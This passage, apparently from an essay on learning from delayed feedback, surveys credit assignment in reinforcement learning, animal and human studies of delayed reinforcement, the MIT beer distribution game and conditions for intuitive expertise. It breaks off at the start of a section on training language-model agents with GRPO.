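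The label turns out to matter less than one might expect. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, considered a learner that sees only the sum of whatever rewards happen to arrive in each round. A shop is in this position if it knows today's sales but not which advertisement brought in each customer. Their solution is to use one advertisement for so long that most of the arriving sales must come from it, then do the same with the next, and drop any that are clearly worse. The learner also ignores the sales during a transitional period between phases. If it knows the average delay and an upper limit on the delays, its regret over T rounds with K options grows no faster than

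√(KT log K) + K × (average delay)

The first term would be present even without delay, and in a long campaign it is far larger than the second. But the method works only because the learner decides what to show and when. Pike-Burke and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" for a passive learner with no further information.

Later researchers extended the theory to many other settings. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites algorithms for stable rewards, for adversarial rewards, and for tasks in which each action changes the next situation.

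The main difficulty with distant feedback is that earlier choices can affect later ones, not the delay itself. In chess, every move changes the value of all later moves. A website choosing which advertisements to show has an easier problem, because showing an advertisement to one visitor doesn't change what the next visitor will do.

### Seeing the world late

Delayed observation can limit an agent's performance even when it has nothing left to learn. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, proves that a longer delay lowers the highest total reward an agent can reach. If a driver travelling at 30 metres a second sees the road a quarter of a second late, the car is 7.5 metres further on than it looks. In a perfectly predictable world, the driver could work out the current situation from the last view and the steering since then. The loss comes from chance events during the delay,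 such as a child stepping off the pavement.

One remedy is to treat the last observation, together with all the actions taken since, as the current situation. This gives the agent all the information available to it, but multiplies the number of situations. With four possible actions and a delay of ten steps, each observation can be followed by 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of actions.

The problem is easy to miss in simulations, because a simulated game can be paused while the program chooses its move. Liotet cites an argument that this gives programs an unfair advantage over people, who take about a quarter of a second to react. He also cites a study of a real robot in which the two main obstacles to learning were delay and the choice of which actions the robot could take.

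### A corridor worked by hand

The difficulty of crediting an action that lies many steps back shows up even in a tiny example. Suppose a corridor has four cells, A to D, and a learner gets a reward of 1 when it leaves D through the exit. Nothing else earns anything. The learner stores a value for each cell, which is its estimate of the reward still to come from there. After every step it makes the adjustment

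V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

where s is the cell it has just left, s′ is the cell it has entered, and r is the reward for the step. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. The discount factor γ, which is at most one, sets how much a reward loses in value for each step of waiting. Researchers call this one-step temporal-difference learning, because it learns from the difference between two successive estimates. Samuel's checkers program used a similar idea.

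Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, all the values start at zero, and the learner walks straight to the exit each time.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After walk 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After walk 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After walk 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After walk 4 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

With each walk, the reward begins to affect the estimate for one more cell further back, and the effect is weak when it first reaches a distant cell. The true value of every cell is 1, but after four walks the learner estimates A's value at only 0.0625. In a corridor of 100 cells, the learner would learn nothing about the first cell from the first 99 walks, and its estimate for that cell would take 199 walks to reach half the true value.

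The number of walks grows in proportion to the distance, which is slow but manageable. However, a learning rate of 0.5 makes every estimate depend mainly on the last few walks, which is a bad idea if the rewards are random. A more cautious learner that gives all its past walks equal weight would need roughly 9,000 walks for the first of ten cells to reach half its true value, and roughly 200 million for the first of twenty. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) similarly prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its initial errors grows exponentially with the delay.

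Discounting adds a separate problem. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward keeps 0.37 of its value after 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰) and only 0.00004 after 1,000. Even a learner with perfect estimates would then prefer a reward of 0.001 now to a reward of 1 in a thousand steps, because its objective gives the distant future almost no weight. Raising γ to 0.999 lets a reward keep 0.37 of its value after 1,000 steps, but it also makes every estimate depend much more on chance events in the distant future.

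### The noise of a whole episode

The learner could instead wait until it reaches the exit and then adjust every cell's value towards the total it received. All four values would rise to 0.5 after the first walk. This is called Monte Carlo learning. Distance doesn't slow it down in the corridor, where nothing random happens, but most tasks involve many random events, and all of them affect the total.

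Suppose the right first choice in an episode raises the final total by 1, and every later step adds or subtracts 1 at random. Over T steps, the random changes typically add up to about √T in either direction, which is 10 for 100 steps and 32 for 1,000. To detect the difference between the two choices at two standard errors, a common rule of thumb, the learner needs about 8T episodes with each choice. That is 800 episodes per choice when episodes last 100 steps, and 8,000 when they last 1,000. Because the episodes are also longer, the total number of steps rises from 160,000 to 16 million. If the reward came immediately, with the noise of only one step, eight tries of each choice would be enough.

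Pignatelli and colleagues expect this to get worse as researchers take on more realistic tasks, because each action then affects a smaller part of the outcome.

Many programs use a compromise called TD(λ), which immediately passes some of each surprise back to earlier steps. The share is multiplied by λ for each step back. At the common setting of λ = 0.9, a step 100 places back gets about 0.00003 of the surprise, so TD(λ) helps mainly over short distances.

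### Turning one late reward into many prompt ones

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tried to remove the delay. Their method, RUDDER, trains a network on records of finished episodes to predict the final total reward at every step. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as its reward. If the predicted chance of winning a game rises from 50% to 80% after a move, the move immediately earns 0.3. These changes, plus a correction at the end for any remaining error, add up to the episode's original total, so the best behaviour stays the same. If the predictions were perfect, the learner would only have to average the immediate rewards for each action.

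This remedy matters for the larger question about pattern recognition because Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe it as turning reinforcement learning into a pattern recognition task. In their example, a person who repairs and sells watches wants to know whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. The profit depends partly on delivery costs, which depend partly on the weather. A network that has learned from past deliveries how much bad weather costs can account for the weather's effect on profit, which makes the effect of the repair easier to see. Pattern recognition can therefore handle much of credit assignment, provided the learner has enough finished episodes, including some that went unusually well or badly.

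The researchers tested RUDDER on three small tasks. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid. If it starts by going up and then right, it loses 50 points at once but gains 150 at the end. Any other start gains 50 points at once and nothing later, and all moves after the second are random. In another, an agent can run from a time bomb or first try to defuse it. Defusing works only half the time, but success brings 1,000 points at the end. RUDDER learned faster than every competing method on all three tasks, and its lead over temporal-difference learning grew roughly exponentially with the delay. The tasks favour RUDDER because the researchers designed them to expose the weaknesses of the other methods.

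The results for Atari games were more modest. Adding RUDDER to a standard program made learning faster in 32 of 52 games and slower in 20. Final scores were higher in 29 games and lower in 23, based on only three training runs per game. The improvement was clearest in four games the researchers chose for their late rewards. In one of these, Bowling, the network moved the reward from the end of the episode to the moments when the agent steered the ball towards the pins. The researchers warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, that its network has trouble with very long sequences, and that it can create misleading rewards.

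#### The same games with prompt and late points

Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2021), in *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks*, measured the cost of distance more directly. They trained the same program on Atari games in two ways. It either received points as it earned them, or received nothing until the end of the episode and then the whole sum. In a third version, a network called InferNet guessed a reward for every step. It learned to make these guesses add up to the sum at the end. These are some of the scores:

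| Game | Approximate steps per episode | Points as earned | One sum at the end | Sum divided up by InferNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 120 | 42 | 0.8 | 8.3 |
| Seaquest | 200 | 93 | 40 | 83 |
| Freeway | 2,000 | 32 | 3.4 | 21.7 |
| Pong | 1,000 | 19.5 | −17 | −20.8 |
| Bowling | 2,350 | 30 | 27 | 30.8 |

Delaying the points and giving them as a single sum ruined the program's play in Breakout, Freeway and Pong. The delay did less harm in Bowling, which already awards its points late. With InferNet, the program did better than with the single delayed sum in 32 of 40 games, but it matched or beat its results with immediate points in only eight. InferNet recovered much of the loss in some games and none of it in Pong.

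The comparison is unusually clean because nothing about the game changes, but it combines two effects, since the single sum comes late and also hides how many points each action earned. The scores are also low because the researchers, to save computing, let the program keep only its last 10,000 steps for training instead of the usual million.

A further test added random noise to every reward. In Breakout, the score of the program with immediate points fell from 42 to 2.6, while the program with InferNet scored 16. A network that learns the typical reward for a kind of step averages out some of the noise. But 16 is nearly twice what InferNet scored without noise, so scores probably varied a lot between training runs.

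Sanz Ausin and colleagues also applied InferNet to hospital records, where feedback really does come late. They used 5,928 visits by patients at risk of septic shock, half of whom went into shock. Patients went into shock less often when their doctors' decisions agreed more closely with the program's. This correlation is weak evidence that the program's advice would prevent shock, because doctors treat sicker patients differently, and those patients are more likely to go into shock whatever the treatment.

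#### One sum and a thousand unknowns

Methods like InferNet must infer 1,000 rewards from a single sum when an episode has 1,000 steps, and many ways of dividing the sum will fit. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reduces both this ambiguity and the computation required. Its method picks K of an episode's T steps at random, adds up the rewards the network predicts for them, multiplies by T/K, and trains the network to bring the result close to the true sum. This favours solutions in which the steps of an episode earn similar rewards. When K = 1, the network gives each step an equal share of the sum, averaged over all the episodes in which that step occurred. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes the method as a trade-off between the complexity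 of the division and its accuracy.

All this assumes that the final result is roughly a sum of separate contributions. That holds for a robot scored on the distance it has run, but not for a task that gives a reward only if the agent both picks up a key and finds the right door. The classifier with two lamps failed for a similar reason, because the information lay only in their combination. Ren and colleagues note that without structure such as additivity, an agent may have to try every possible sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially.

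### Remembering something is not the same as crediting it

A transformer can look directly at any earlier point in a long text, which might help it connect a reward with an action from long ago. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* by separating two demands that earlier tests had often mixed up. A task's memory length is how far back an agent must remember to act well. Its credit assignment length is how many steps must pass before the best action has earned more reward than every alternative.

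By these definitions, late observations make heavy demands on memory but not on credit assignment, while late rewards can be demanding in both ways.

Ni and colleagues used a corridor with a fork at the far end. In the easier version, a sign at the start shows which way to turn at the fork. The agent has to remember the sign for the whole walk, but it loses a little reward as soon as it falls behind, and this immediate feedback trains it to keep walking. In the harder version, the sign is one step to the left of the start. The agent must first step away from the goal to read it, and it is rewarded for that step only at the end of the walk.

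In the easier corridor, transformers succeeded with walks of up to 1,500 steps, while an older kind of recurrent network began to fail at 250. When the sign was one step to the left, both failed at 250 steps. The transformers could remember a sign for that long and did reach the fork, so neither memory nor navigation was the obstacle. Stepping left to read the sign also brings no extra reward until the agent has learned to use the sign at the fork.

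Transformers helped at distances of around 100 steps, and adding layers improved them further. At 250 steps they didn't help, and four layers were no better than two. Ni and colleagues conclude that transformers improve memory but not long-term credit assignment. These were small networks trained from scratch in at most ten million steps, and all of them used temporal-difference methods, so the 250-step failure is weak evidence of where a large pretrained model would fail. The experiment does show that a learner can be able to look back at an event and still not learn that it mattered.

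### Two kinds of failure in Atari games

All the methods described so far need at least one reward to work with. Suppose a reward lies behind 20 choices between two options, and one wrong choice ends the attempt. A learner choosing at random succeeds once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tries on average. Until then every attempt earns zero, so even a perfect method of credit assignment would have no credit to assign. A small reward after the tenth choice would help in the same way as Minsky's intermediate goals, by reducing the search to about 1,024 tries for each half. The search is also much shorter if the learner can recover from mistakes. If a wrong choice only means taking one step back in a 20-cell corridor, random steps reach the end after about 400 moves.

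The Atari network of 2015, which did well at many games, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. The player explores a temple and has to cross ropes and ladders and avoid moving dangers to reach a key before earning any points, and most mistakes are fatal. A person sees the key and the doors and guesses what to do, but the network pressed buttons at random and never earned any points to learn from.

*Go-Explore* (2019), by Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues, addressed this problem with a program that kept a list of interesting situations it had reached, returned to one of them, and explored from there. This way, it didn't have to rely on luck to survive the same route again. It averaged over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best. The first version returned to a situation by loading a saved copy of the game, which is impossible in most real situations.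 The researchers then trained a network to play the discovered routes without loading saved copies.

Skiing, by contrast, always gives feedback, because every run reaches the end and produces a score. But the game adds the penalties for missed gates only at the end, long after the turns that caused them. *Agent57* (2020) describes the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari test, including Skiing and Montezuma's Revenge. The program learned a range of playing styles, some that sought out unfamiliar situations and others that pursued points, and some looked further ahead than others. A bandit algorithm chose among the styles according to how well they had been doing. In Skiing, where scores are negative and higher is better, Agent57 averaged about −4,200, slightly better than the human figure of about −4,300.

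Agent57's final scores took 90 billion frames per game, or about 47 years of play at the console's normal speed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor, MEME, that needed far less. In the game Alien, Agent57 scored about 3,100 points after a billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion, while MEME scored 41,000 after 200 million. But 200 million frames is still 39 days of continuous play, compared with the professional player's two hours of practice.

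Atari is also a weaker test of distant feedback than these stories suggest. Ni and colleagues point out that most of its games reward actions almost immediately and need little memory. A high average score across all the games is therefore weak evidence of credit assignment over long delays, and scores on games like Skiing are more informative.

### Practising inside a learned model

A learner with a model of its surroundings doesn't have to walk the corridor repeatedly. After one walk, it knows that A leads to B, B to C, C to D, and D to the reward. It can then work backwards from the reward and set all four values correctly without taking another step. Real models are less reliable, and small errors add up over a long imagined sequence, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. A model also can't include a reward the learner has never encountered, unless the learner has some reason to expect it.

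Some of the best recent results come from this approach. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in 2025 by Danijar Hafner, Jurgis Pasukonis and colleagues, describes Dreamer, a program that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, make better tools and then dig deep underground. Dreamer learned to predict the results of its actions and practised on short imagined sequences. For everything beyond those sequences, it relied on learned values like those in the corridor. It also got a reward for each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond, so it never had to learn the whole task from a single reward at the end.

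Later in 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, reported that a successor found diamonds after learning only from recorded play. Reaching a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the program succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts.

When the hard part is finding the reward, prior knowledge can help more than a better model or better credit assignment. A blind search through 20 two-way choices takes about a million tries, but a player who can guess each choice correctly nine times out of ten needs only about eight. GPT-6 Astra's quick success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is an example of this benefit. Astra had its knowledge before the games began, though, so its success doesn't show that distant rewards are a good way to acquire such knowledge.

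## Does delayed feedback also impair people and animals?

Yes, even a delay of a few seconds can impair learning. Rats take longer to learn that pressing a lever brings food if the food comes late, and people get worse at sorting shapes into certain categories if they have to wait to find out whether they were right. But a rat can learn to avoid a flavor it tasted hours before falling ill, and people can often learn despite a delay when they can put what they are learning into words.

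### Late food

In a common experiment, a rat has two levers, and pressing one of them always brings food. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* compared groups of rats with three different delays between the press and the food. Every group learned which lever worked, but the delays slowed learning. A likely reason is that the rat does other things while it waits. It may sniff the wall, groom itself or press the other lever, and the food then follows those actions more closely than the press that earned it.

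Long delays don't always prevent learning. Rats that get food at intervals tend to drink a lot in between. In *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* (2025), rats licked at high rates when they had to lick to get food, even though the food came rarely and long after the licks. Other rats, whose food didn't depend on licking, licked less. According to the same paper, the length of the delay affects both how well animals learn a response and how often they go on to make it.

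A low response rate can be hard to interpret, because an animal may know that a lever brings food but care little about food that comes late. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* (2023) describes research in which animals strongly preferred the option with the shorter delay even when the other gave more food over time. A signal during the wait can also matter. A light that comes on right after the response and stays on until the food arrives is itself prompt feedback. *Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement* (2026) found that responses that partners had to coordinate were sensitive to both lengthening delays and the presence of a signal during them.

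### A taste and an illness hours later

Rats can learn from feedback that arrives hours late. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist John Garcia and others gave rats a new taste and made them ill hours later with radiation, and the rats then avoided the taste. Animals that eat something poisonous usually feel ill only after the meal is over, so if they could learn only from feedback within seconds, they would never find out which food was to blame.

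A more recent experiment, reported in *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, measured how long the gap can be. Rats drank water sweetened with saccharin, and researchers later injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rats learned to avoid saccharin when the injection came up to 8 hours after the drink, but not when it came 20 hours after. *Conditioned taste aversion in the cricket Gryllus bimaculatus* lists other unusual features of this learning in rats. A single illness is enough, and the memory lasts at least 18 days. Rats learn to avoid new tastes more readily than those of everyday food, and they easily connect illness with the taste of a food, but not with its colour or shape.

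These last two facts help explain how rats learn despite such long delays. In eight hours, a rat sees, hears and does thousands of things, and a learner that considered all of them could not tell which one had made it ill. But the rat may have met only one new taste in that time. If it is disposed to blame illness on new tastes, it can rule out almost everything else, and one experience can be enough for it to learn. The rat therefore seems to start with an expectation about what causes illness. Evolution could have supplied that expectation, since food often does cause illness.

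The same expectation can mislead the rat. In this experiment the injection caused the illness, but the rat still avoided saccharin afterwards. A built-in expectation is an assumption about what the world is usually like, and it makes learning faster only when that assumption is right.

*Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (2025) offers a different explanation of the timing. On this view, learning depends on how long the gap is relative to the usual time between such events. Garcia's rats were months old and had never felt nauseous in the laboratory, so a gap of a few hours was relatively very short. If three months had passed without nausea, three hours would be about 0.14% of that time. Taste aversion would then follow the same laws as other learning and need no special time window. This could well be part of the answer, but it doesn't by itself explain why rats learn to avoid the taste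 and not the colour. It also has to explain why a gap of 20 hours was too long, since 20 hours is still short compared with weeks or months of good health.

Either way, the brain must connect an illness with a taste that is no longer there. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, studied this in mice, which also learn to avoid new flavours but not familiar ones. They found that the brain's representation of the flavour becomes active again after the meal, which helps the mouse connect the flavour with the delayed illness. So the brain can represent the flavour and the illness at the same time, even if they occur hours apart. Much of the research on people also concerns whether the learner still has the earlier event in mind when the feedback arrives.

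### Categories with and without a rule

People can learn some categories as a rule they can state, such as "long lines are A and short lines are B". Others depend on two properties combined. For example, a line might belong to A if its length scores higher than its tilt when both are measured on scales from 0 to 100. Hardly anyone looking at lines on a screen thinks of comparing a length with an angle, but people can learn such categories through practice, usually without being able to say how. Psychologists call learning them an information-integration task.

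Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, tested whether delay affects both kinds of learning. Participants found out whether they were right either immediately or after 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds. Delay reduced their accuracy when the category was a blend, but not when it had a simple rule. The researchers also fitted models of different strategies to each person's answers. With delayed feedback, more people seemed to use a simple rule for the blended task, even though no simple rule could fully solve it.

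Valentin, Maddox and Ashby (2014) report in *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* that, in later experiments, people learned blended categories best when feedback came half a second after their answer. They learned less well when it came immediately or after one second, and very badly when the delay was 2.5 seconds or longer.

The researchers took these results as support for a theory called COVIS, according to which people have two systems for learning categories. A verbal system thinks up rules and tests them, using working memory to keep track. A procedural system gradually connects regions of the range of possible shapes with responses. It depends on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. When someone presses a button, the brain cells involved stay active for a few seconds, and if the result is good, a burst of the chemical dopamine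 strengthens the connections that were just in use. By the time late feedback arrives, the activity has faded and there is nothing left to strengthen. (TD(λ), which passes credit back in shrinking shares, loses distant steps in much the same way.)

#### Does the theory need two systems?

Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, pointed out that a delay can harm one task more than another even if both depend on the same process, because the tasks may need different amounts of learning. In an invented example, people who get prompt feedback score 80% on the rule and 65% on the blend after 200 answers. Another group gets delayed feedback and needs 400 answers to reach 80% on the rule. If both scores reflect a single quantity, such as how much people have learned, the delayed group should also score 65% on the blend.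 If it scores only 55%, one quantity can't explain both results.

Dunn and colleagues applied this stricter test in four experiments. In the first, an image similar to the shapes filled the screen during the delay. The results passed the test, so at least two quantities were involved, as COVIS predicts. But when they used a fixed pattern that looked less like the shapes, delay no longer harmed the blended task more than the rule task. The difference also shrank when they told people the correct category after a mistake, instead of only telling them they were wrong.

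Under COVIS, what people look at during the delay shouldn't matter. A natural explanation is that people try to keep the shape in mind until the feedback comes, and a similar image interferes with their memory of it. Defenders of COVIS can reply that people who hold a picture in mind are using the other system to get around the delay. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because defenders could then attribute almost any success with delayed feedback to the other system.

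#### Six answers and six tones

A second series of experiments, published in 2014 by Smith, Boomer and colleagues as *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, used a harsher delay. People saw their results only after categorising a whole block of shapes, with the correct answers grouped first and then the mistakes. They could still learn categories defined by a simple rule, but not blended ones.

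Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, repeated this test and a critical reply to it. Their participants categorised six shapes and then heard a high tone for each correct answer, followed by a low tone for each mistake. The shapes were rectangles of dots that varied in size and density, or lines that varied in length and tilt. The critics had argued that the blended task was harder simply because it had two relevant properties, so they had added a rule that also has two, "short, upright lines belong in A". These are average percentages of correct answers among the last 100 of 600:

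| Task | Feedback after each answer | Feedback after six answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dots, one-property rule | 85 | 84 |
| Dots, blend | 82 | 71 |
| Lines, two-property rule | 82 | 74 |
| Dots, two-property rule | 76 | 72 |
| Dots, blend arranged to match the two-property rule | 84 | 70 |

The results with lines supported the critics. When Edmunds and colleagues compared the two-property rule with a blend, deferred feedback lowered the average from 82% to 71%, with no sign that it harmed the blend more. With dots, it clearly harmed the blend more than either rule, and a repeat of the experiment gave nearly the same figures. So neither COVIS nor the critics' explanation fits all the results. Edmunds and colleagues suggest that people may have used only one property for the dots when the rule required two, but they add that people should then have done the same with the blend.

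The table probably understates the harm, because Edmunds and colleagues left out everyone who scored below 60% at the end. This excluded 8 of the 24 people in the first blended group with deferred feedback but only 1 of the 21 who had the one-property rule.

In the second row's task, the typical A had a size of 40 and a density of 60, and the typical B had the reverse. Anyone who used both properties perfectly would have been right almost every time, while someone who went by size alone would have been right about 77% of the time. The people who got deferred feedback were right 71% of the time, no better than if they had gone by size alone.

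People who hear six tones at the end of a block can tell how many of their answers were right, but not which ones. Knowing the total is enough to test a rule. If someone has called every large rectangle B and hears six high tones, the rule is probably right, and it doesn't matter which tone belongs to which rectangle. The person has in effect made one decision, to use the rule, and the total is feedback on that decision. Someone learning shape by shape has made six decisions and can't tell which to change. A two-property rule falls in between, because a bad total shows that something is wrong with the rule but not which half. This would explain much of the pattern without two separate brain systems, though not the difference between dots and lines.

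#### The part of a rule that people learn by feel

People may struggle to learn even part of a simple rule from late feedback. Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby (2026), in *Is There a Criterion in Criterial Learning?*, told participants the rule, for example that patterns with thick bars belong in A and those with thin bars in B. The participants only had to learn how thick a bar must be to count as thick, and they got a new problem whenever they had been right nine times out of ten. When feedback came 3.5 seconds late, they needed more attempts and solved fewer problems. An equally long pause between one answer and the next pattern did no harm, so the extra time itself didn't cause the difficulty.

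In a second experiment, the shapes varied in six ways, such as being one of two colours, and people had to discover which of the six mattered. Delaying feedback made no difference. Delay therefore seems to disrupt learning where a boundary lies, but not choosing which rule to use. That would mean delay can impair the recognition a rule depends on, such as deciding what counts as thick, without impairing the reasoning used to choose the rule.

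The first result is fragile. Crossley and colleagues excluded people who learned unusually slowly, leaving 11 to 17 in each group, and report that the difference disappears if those people are included. The result also conflicts with the earlier finding that delays of up to ten seconds don't affect how well people learn rules.

### Patients with Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease reduces the supply of dopamine to the striatum. If the striatum handles immediate feedback and something else handles delayed feedback, patients should have trouble only when feedback is immediate. Karin Foerde and Daphna Shohamy reported this result in 2011. According to *Instrumental learning in social interactions*, patients learned associations less well than healthy people from immediate feedback but equally well from delayed feedback. In brain scans of healthy people, part of the striatum was more active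 with immediate feedback, and the hippocampus was more active with delayed feedback. The hippocampus helps people remember particular events, and the healthy participants remembered the feedback events better when the feedback was delayed.

The patients' results are stronger evidence than the scans. If delayed feedback were just a harder version of the same task, damage to the learning system should have made it even harder for the patients. They performed normally, which suggests that they were learning in another way. *Feedback Timing Modulates Probabilistic Learning in Adults with ADHD* describes a similar contrast in a task where people learn to predict the weather from patterns on cards. Parkinson's patients did poorly when they had to guess and be corrected, but normally when they saw the cards and the weather together without guessing.

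Experiments on rats don't fit this division. In the lever-pressing experiment, rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, learned as well as other rats when the food came at once but worse when it came late. *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice* found that delays harmed learning less in rats with a damaged hippocampus than in healthy rats. Both results are the opposite of what one would expect if the striatum dealt with prompt feedback and the hippocampus with late feedback. However, the rats' tasks were very different from the human ones, since the rats could do other things while they waited, and the striatum has several parts that may have different functions. The human results still suggest that there is more than one way to learn from feedback, but not that each region has its own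 range of delays.

Small differences in method may also affect the results. *The effect of feedback timing on category learning and feedback processing* (2024) did not reproduce the results of an earlier comparison of younger and older adults, and suggests this may be partly because "immediate" feedback came after half a second in one study and a full second in the other.

### The beer game

In these experiments the delays lasted seconds and people had little to reason about. Managers may wait weeks for the results of a decision, but they can keep records and think. The beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students, tests how much this helps. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed the results of 11 teams of students and executives.

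Each team has a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player receives orders from the next player down the line, ships beer, and decides how much to order from the next player up or, at the factory, how much to brew. An order takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. Every case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and every case of unfilled orders costs $1. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

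The teams' costs were on average ten times as high as those of a computer that used a simple ordering formula with the same limited information. (The lowest possible costs, which Sterman couldn't calculate, may have been lower still.) Typically, stocks ran out along the whole chain, players ordered more and more, and then all the beer arrived. Orders at the factory peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than eight.

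The main cause was that players forgot about beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman compares them to a hungry person in a restaurant who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, because the first one hasn't come yet. He describes the players' orders with the formula

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on the way)

where α is the share of any shortage that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the beer on the way that the player takes into account. The best value of β was 1, but the players' average was 0.34.

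One factory player had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. If this player is 20 cases short and new orders take three weeks to arrive, the player orders 13 extra cases in each of those weeks because the stock is still 20 short. That makes 39 cases to fill a gap of 20. With a β of 1, the extra orders would be 13, 4.6 and 1.6, or about 19 in all. In the actual game, this player's orders reached 50 cases a week and the stock later rose to 69.

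Afterwards, Sterman asked players to draw what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise followed by a fall and blamed the customers for their losses. Some refused to believe the true figures. This mistake matters more than the poor scores because players who blame the customers will try to predict customer orders better next time, and better predictions would not have prevented the over-ordering.

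The game exaggerates some difficulties. Each team played only once, under time pressure, and better communication might have helped a lot. Sterman doesn't believe that real managers forget what they have ordered. He thinks the same problem arises in markets where many firms invest at once and can't see what the others have already started, as in commercial building. But the players ignored information they had in front of them, since they had written down every order they placed.

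### When experience teaches

Some professionals do learn from long experience, and Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out which ones in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied skilled people such as fire commanders, who often act on the first plan that comes to mind and are usually right. The two researchers expected to disagree but agreed on most points.

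Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back something from memory, as a familiar position does for a chess master. Such recognition deserves trust when the environment contains cues that predict what will happen and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them. Experienced nurses can tell that a newborn has a serious infection before the blood test shows it, from signs that some of them couldn't at first describe. Experts on world politics, by contrast, forecast distant events no better than ordinary newspaper readers, probably because nobody can predict such events.

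Feedback is part of the second condition. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and college admissions officers. The factors that separated the two groups included predictability, amount of experience and the availability of good feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under identifiable conditions.

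Stockbrokers see prices move every day, but prompt feedback can't make up for an unpredictable environment. Late feedback would do less harm if each result came back with a label and a record of the decision, but often the result doesn't come back at all. An admissions officer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Some feedback is also misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would get typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease himself, and each correct prediction made him more confident.

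Confidence is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

### How far reasoning makes up for delay

Explicit reasoning seems to help most when people have a short list of possible explanations that includes the right one. Participants in Crossley and colleagues' study had six properties to choose from, and delaying feedback didn't impair their learning. They only had to remember which rule they were testing. The beer game players waited longer and had a written record, but most never considered that their own orders had caused the trouble, so they didn't correct their mistake even after seeing the record and the final result.

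Two findings suggest that inconsistency is the smaller part of the problem. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of 29 clinicians who judged from test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Formulas that imitated each clinician's judgements were almost always more accurate than the clinician, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. When Sterman replaced beer game players with formulas fitted to their own decisions, costs fell by only about 5%. The formulas were more consistent than the players, but they still left out most of the beer on order. With the best settings, which count all of that beer, the same formula cut costs by about 90%.

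Sterman found those settings by simulating the game on a computer with many different values, which let him see each outcome without waiting 36 weeks. A person with an accurate model of the situation can learn from late feedback in much the same way, by trying out decisions in the model first. The players had no such model, and they didn't learn one from a single game in which the results of each order arrived weeks later, mixed with those of the other orders.

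## Are language-model agents limited by distant feedback?

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns. It writes a command, reads the result that a program or web page returns, and decides what to do next. Distant feedback makes agents harder to train, because developers have to adjust the model's weights using a result that may arrive only after a million tokens. Carrying out a long task is a separate problem, because the weights usually stay fixed while an agent works. An agent can therefore finish a task that takes days even if nobody trained it on one that long, provided it makes few mistakes or fixes them.

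### One reward for every token

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, as the method that is becoming standard for training agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out these steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times.
2. Each attempt gets a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training program turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of the group:

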